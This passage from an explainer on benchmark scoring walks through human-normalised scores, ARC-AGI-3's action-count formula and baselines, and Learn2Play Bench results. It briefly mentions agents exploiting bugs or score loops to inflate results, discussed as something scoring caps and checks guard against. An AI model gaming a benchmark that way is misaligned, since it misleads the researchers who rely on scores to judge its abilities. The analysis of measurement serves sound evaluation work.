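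Delfosse and colleagues also recruited 128 or 134 ordinary players online (the paper gives both numbers) to play one game each. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. People scored higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games, slightly lower in Bank Heist, and more clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man, where the change was a new maze. IMPALA, by contrast, lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15 games.

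People scored more in the altered versions of Kangaroo and Seaquest than in the originals, even though removing enemies also removed the points for defeating them. Plenty of points were still available, so an agent's lower score in these versions can't be explained only by a lack of points to earn.

The comparison favours people in two ways. They could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the altered game, while the agents could not. The researchers also chose these 15 changes partly because most agents did badly on them. The study is good evidence that high scores can hide fragile strategies, but its average drop does not estimate how agents would cope with a typical change. The title is also broader than the claim, since the paper defines intelligence narrowly as the ability to adapt to simplified tasks.

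Human-normalised scores need particular care in altered games. Delfosse and colleagues measured random play again in each version but kept the human scores from the original games. In Star Gunner, making the flying enemies stand still raised IMPALA's average from 166,881 points to 878,106. Using the original game's random and human baselines, its human-normalised score rose from about 1,730% to 9,120%. A person would probably score more in that version too, so researchers would need to measure people on the altered game to calculate a proper human-normalised score.

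For this reason, Delfosse and colleagues also report the change in each player's lead over random play:

performance change = (altered lead − original lead) ÷ |original lead|.

A value of −100% means that the player has fallen to the level of random play, and +100% means that its lead over random play has doubled. The measure compares each player only with itself, so it needs no human baseline, but it doesn't show whether an agent still plays better than a person after the change.

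### Checking a headline number

These checks cover most of the ways in which a claim of human-level or superhuman play can mislead:

- **Find the human.** Look for the source of the human scores and check whether they come from the tester, the Wang table or world records.
- **Find the threshold.** "Human-level" may mean 75%, and "superhuman" may mean only 101%.
- **Count the games.** Look for the number above 100% and the scores in the worst five or six. A mean or median can't provide either.
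- **Look for one dominant game.** Divide the highest score by the number of games to see how much it adds to the mean.
- **Compare the playing conditions.** The time limit, starting positions and sticky actions should match those for the human. If they don't, the percentage is only approximate.
- **Check how the score was chosen.** A peak during training is usually higher than an average at a fixed point.
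- **Convert the training frames into time.** At 60 frames a second, 200 million frames is about 39 days and 100 billion is about 53 years.
- **Ask what earned the points.** Videos, counts of completed goals and tests on altered games can reveal a loop or shortcut that the score conceals.

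## Setting up human normalisation for a new game benchmark

Most Atari researchers copied their human scores from an earlier table. Designers of a new benchmark have to find and test their own human players, and they can also choose a different formula. ARC-AGI-3 and Learn2Play Bench, both from 2026, differ greatly in how they do this. Both test agents built on large language models, which receive the state of the game and reply with their next move.

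The ARC Prize Foundation, which designs reasoning tests and runs prize competitions on them, launched ARC-AGI-3 in March. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small puzzle games, called environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal. The game waits for each move, so fast reactions don't help. Each environment has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones.

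Only 25 of the environments are public. The foundation keeps the other 110 private so that developers can't prepare agents for them. It uses half of these to test commercial models and half for its competition.

### Whom to test

The foundation paid members of the public $115 to $140 to come to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90 minutes, plus $5 for each environment they solved. They had one attempt at each environment, lasting at most 30 minutes. About ten people tried each one. 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate environments, and the foundation considered only environments that at least two people had solved completely.

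ARC Prize at first collected human plays online, but its *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* explains that some players might have practised anonymously before logging in, so the first game recorded for them may not have been the first they played.

Testing many people on games they have never seen avoids two weaknesses of the Atari baseline. The result no longer depends on one tester, and the humans and the agent both start without practice at the game. Every action they take to explore counts equally against both.

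Another problem is that the payments rewarded people for solving environments, while the benchmark measures how few actions a player needs. People hoping to earn another $5 before the session ended had a reason to hurry, but no reason to limit their actions. They could probably have used fewer if the foundation had paid them to.

### Counting actions instead of points

For each level that the agent completes, the score compares its number of actions, a, with the human baseline, h:

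level score = min(1.15, (h ÷ a)²).

A level that the agent doesn't complete scores zero. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between them. The baseline h comes from the "upper median" player. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the foundation ranks everyone who completed the level, fewest actions first. If m people completed it, h comes from the player in place ⌊m ÷ 2⌋ + 1, where the brackets mean rounding down. With four or five people, that is the player in third place.

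The score for an environment is a weighted average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. It also has a ceiling:

environment score = min(sum of completed levels' weights ÷ sum of all weights, sum of (weight × level score) ÷ sum of all weights).

The benchmark score is the plain average over all environments.

The equation in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper applies the 1.15 limit before squaring, which would allow a level score of 132%. The paper's text, the documentation and ARC Prize's software changelog (2026) all give the maximum as 115%, so the formula above uses that maximum.

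Suppose an agent completes five levels of a six-level environment:

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 115% (156% before the cap) | 1 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 25 | 50 | 25% | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 64% | 4 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | 100 | 25% | 5 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 60 | Not completed | 0% | 6 | 0 |

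The weights add up to 21 and the last column to 7.71, so the environment score is 7.71 ÷ 21 = 36.7%. The ceiling is 15 ÷ 21 = 71.4% and has no effect here. A plain average of the six level scores would be 54.8%.

Counting actions prevents the enormous scores that distort Atari means, because every puzzle takes some minimum number of actions to finish. An agent also gains nothing by collecting the same bonus forever. The method only works for games that can be finished, though, so it would make little sense for an Atari game in which the aim is to survive.

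Very short levels have a version of the small-gap problem. One extra action cuts the level score from 100% to 64% when the baseline is four actions, but only to 96% when it is 50. The short levels tend to come early and have low weights, so the effect on the overall score is small.

### Squares, weights and caps

Squaring the ratio is meant to separate agents that play nearly as efficiently as people from those that don't. An agent that took twice as many actions as the human would get 25%, instead of the 50% it would get with a plain ratio, which the foundation considered too generous.

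However, squaring compresses the differences between weak agents. The forum user momom2, who wrote a critique of the paper, objected that the score is informative mainly when an agent is close to human level, and called the launch comparison between people and AI "basically p-hacking". At launch, the four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%.

The foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the human baseline on a level, and finishing exactly at that limit earns (1 ÷ 5)² = 4%. An agent that completed every level would therefore score at least 4%, so squaring can't explain the launch models' lower scores. They must have failed to complete most of the levels.

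Because later levels have more weight, a lucky success on the tutorial level adds very little to the score. But later levels also have the least reliable baselines, because fewer people reach them. Suppose only two people complete the last level, in 60 and 120 actions. The baseline is the slower player's 120, so an agent that takes 120 actions gets 100%. If a third person had completed the level in 60 actions, the baseline would have been 60 and the same agent would have got 25%.

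The cap on each level limits how much a shortcut can raise the score. If people need 20 actions and an agent finds a bug that lets it finish in two, the uncapped score would be 10,000%. The cap was originally 100%, so a player could beat the baseline easily on every level but one and still finish below 100%. The cap is now 115%, so good results on some levels can partly make up for a bad result on another. A player who takes 20% fewer actions than the baseline on one level and 20% more on another of equal weight now averages 92%, up from 85%.

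The ceiling on the environment score stops an agent from using this extra credit to make up for levels it never completed.

### What the average person would score

The human baseline ignores people who fail to complete a level. Some such rule is necessary because those people have no action count to rank, but it makes a score of 100% a different standard on different levels. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists how many people played and solved each public environment. The last two columns below apply the upper-median rule to the final level.

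| Environment | People who played | Completed the final level | Baseline player's place | Share of all players who did at least that well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 6th | 60% |
| tu93 | 13 | 9 | 5th | 38% |
| ls20 | 13 | 6 | 4th | 31% |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 2nd | 14% |

Players solved an environment completely in 145 of 342 recorded plays, or 42%. In 15 of the 25 public environments, fewer than half of the players reached the end. The typical player therefore didn't finish those environments, although ARC Prize describes its baseline as reflecting typical human play.

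The average person would therefore score well below 100%. Five of the public environments had exactly ten plays each, and ARC Prize lists how many levels each player completed. Even with perfect efficiency, the ceiling would have limited their average score to 67%. Their real average must have been lower, since nobody plays that consistently. This fits momom2's estimate, based on the paper's graphs, that the average person would score 40% to 80%.

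At launch, the foundation compared two different quantities when it said that people could solve 100% of the environments while AI scored below 1%. The 100% means that at least two people solved each environment, which was guaranteed because the foundation rejected any environment that fewer than two people solved. The AI score measures efficiency. On that measure, people would have scored perhaps 50%, so the gap was still huge.

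On an older test in the same series, the human score could be reported as either 64% or 99%, depending on the statistic chosen. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a forum post, cites a study in which 1,729 online workers tried the original ARC puzzles. They averaged 64% on the public evaluation set, but 99% of the puzzles in that set were solved by at least one of the ten or so workers assigned to each.

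The human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 at launch was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize switched to the median in April because luck had too much influence. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make the lowest action count impossible to achieve, however well the player did afterwards.

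Suppose the second-best player needs 40 actions, the median player needs 60 and an agent needs 80. The agent's level score is 25% with the old baseline and 56% with the new one. ARC Prize found that the April changes, including the higher cap, raised scores by only about half a percentage point. For AI, this was partly because the models completed so few levels. The same change would affect an agent in the middle of the scale much more.

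### Making random play worthless

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't subtract a random baseline. Instead, the ARC Prize Foundation designed the games so that random play scores almost nothing. It ran random players for up to a million steps and required that they solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. It allowed a higher rate on tutorial levels, such as the first level of the game ls20, which a random player solves once in 355 tries.

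Designing a new game so that random play always scores zero rules out a case like Video Pinball. It also removes one source of error from the formula, since there is no random average to measure. Designers who use existing games can't change the ones in which random play already earns points.

### Results, and what the agent may remember

The launch scores are long out of date. ARC Prize's results table lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, all from November 2026. Among smaller or cheaper models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.44% in September and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% in October.

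These scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. With the foundation's standard harness, a model can keep notes as it plays. A provider adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that model's scores with both setups, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the standard-harness scores for three other models.

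| Model | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness, while GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score overall. The standard harness treats every company's model the same way, so it is better for comparing models.

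There is a good case for using the adapter when comparing a model with a person, because human players remember what they have tried and why, and the testers didn't have to rely on a few notes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) made a similar point about GPT-5.6 in July, arguing that agents do best when they remember what they have done.

The foundation had originally rejected special harnesses for its official scores because they can contain human knowledge about particular games. One such harness, which researchers wrote using a few of the public games, raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one environment but left it at 0% on another. This objection applies less to memory, because a provider adapter only helps the model keep its own knowledge.

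GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, so the baseline is no longer difficult for the best models to beat. Because scores are capped, they can't show any further progress. A model that needed half as many actions as GPT-6.2 would also score 100%. The foundation has estimated the fewest actions that each environment requires once a player understands it, and these estimates could serve as a second, higher standard, much as world records do for Atari. The foundation is instead working on a successor, ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal reports is due in early 2027.

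The score also leaves out cost. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning setting, at a cost of $26,098. At the medium setting it scored 38.6% and cost $48,090, because it needed more moves and therefore more calls to the model. Participation fees for the entire human study would total $56,000 to $68,000 if each person attended one session.

### Learn2Play Bench: points over repeated attempts

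In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) kept points as the measure and let players try each game several times. They wrote 20 text games with hidden and often perverse rules. In one, players get promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch rather than by working hard. Each game describes the situation, lists the available actions and gives a score at the end of each episode.

An agent plays 15 of the games for five episodes and the five hardest for ten, and it can use what it has learned in earlier episodes. Li and colleagues' protocol calls for three separate trials. They normalise the scores in each game and calculate four measures, including these three:

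- Max is the best episode in each trial, averaged over the trials.
- Mean is the average over all episodes.
- Learning gain is the average of the last few episodes minus the average of the first few. "A few" means two for a five-episode game and three for a ten-episode game.

| Player | Max | Mean | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
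| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 |
| Human Top-1 | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Human Top-3 | 79.1 | 50.1 | 18.9 |
| Human Top-5 | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 |

Li and colleagues' conclusion that the top human players reach higher peak scores than the agents is true only of the Top-1 result. Claude Opus 5.5 has a higher Max than the human Top-3 and a higher Mean than every human group.

They also selected the human groups by Max, so the comparison on Max favours people who had a lucky episode. Using the best players as the human baseline leaves agents more room to improve than using the median would. But the baseline rises as researchers test more people, since the best of 50 players will usually beat the best of ten.

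Having several attempts also raises Max, even when the player learns nothing from them. In one condition, an agent using Kimi K3 forgot everything between episodes. Its learning gain was close to zero, at 0.3, but its Max was 54.7 and its Mean was 31.9. Most of that 23-point difference must come from picking the best episode. A designer who wants to measure learning should look at the gain, or at least run the same agent without memory for comparison.

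The benchmark gives each of the five hardest games three times the weight of any other game, so that together they make up half of the total and the easier games don't dominate it. But Li and colleagues identified the hardest games through pilot tests with agents, not people, which probably lowers agents' totals relative to people's.

### Dividing by a human score without subtracting random play

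The main results for Learn2Play Bench don't include a random player. This matters if a normalised score is simply the agent's points divided by a human-derived reference score. Let p be random play's share of the reference score, and let s be the score that the usual formula would give. Then

plain share = p + (1 − p) × s.

Random play now scores p instead of zero, and every difference between agents shrinks by a factor of 1 − p.

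| Random play's share of the reference | Random player | Agent halfway from random to human | Agent at 200% on the usual scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% | 200% |
| 20% | 20% | 60% | 180% |
| 60% | 60% | 80% | 140% |

Learning gains shrink by the same factor. If random play earns 60% of the reference score, a gain of 20 points under the usual formula becomes a gain of 8. Games where random play does well therefore have less influence on which agent ranks first in an average over many games.

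Dividing the agent's score by the human score, without subtracting the random score from each, prevents a human score close to random play's from making the denominator tiny or negative. This ratio works best when scores start at zero and random play earns little. Otherwise, designers can still report the random player's score beside the others. This would be easy in Learn2Play Bench, because the games list the available actions and a program could choose among them at random.

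### Publishing the human plays

ARC Prize has released step-by-step recordings of all 342 human plays of the public environments. Other researchers can use them to replace the median with a different statistic, count the people who failed, or resample the players to see how uncertain a baseline is. The recordings don't cover the private environments that determine the official scores, so outsiders can check the method but not the baselines that define an official score of 100%.

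Designers also need to put a date on their scoring rules. An ARC-AGI-3 score from March 2026 uses the second-best player as the human baseline and a cap of 100%, while one from May uses the median and a cap of 115%. Converting one into the other requires the action counts for each level.
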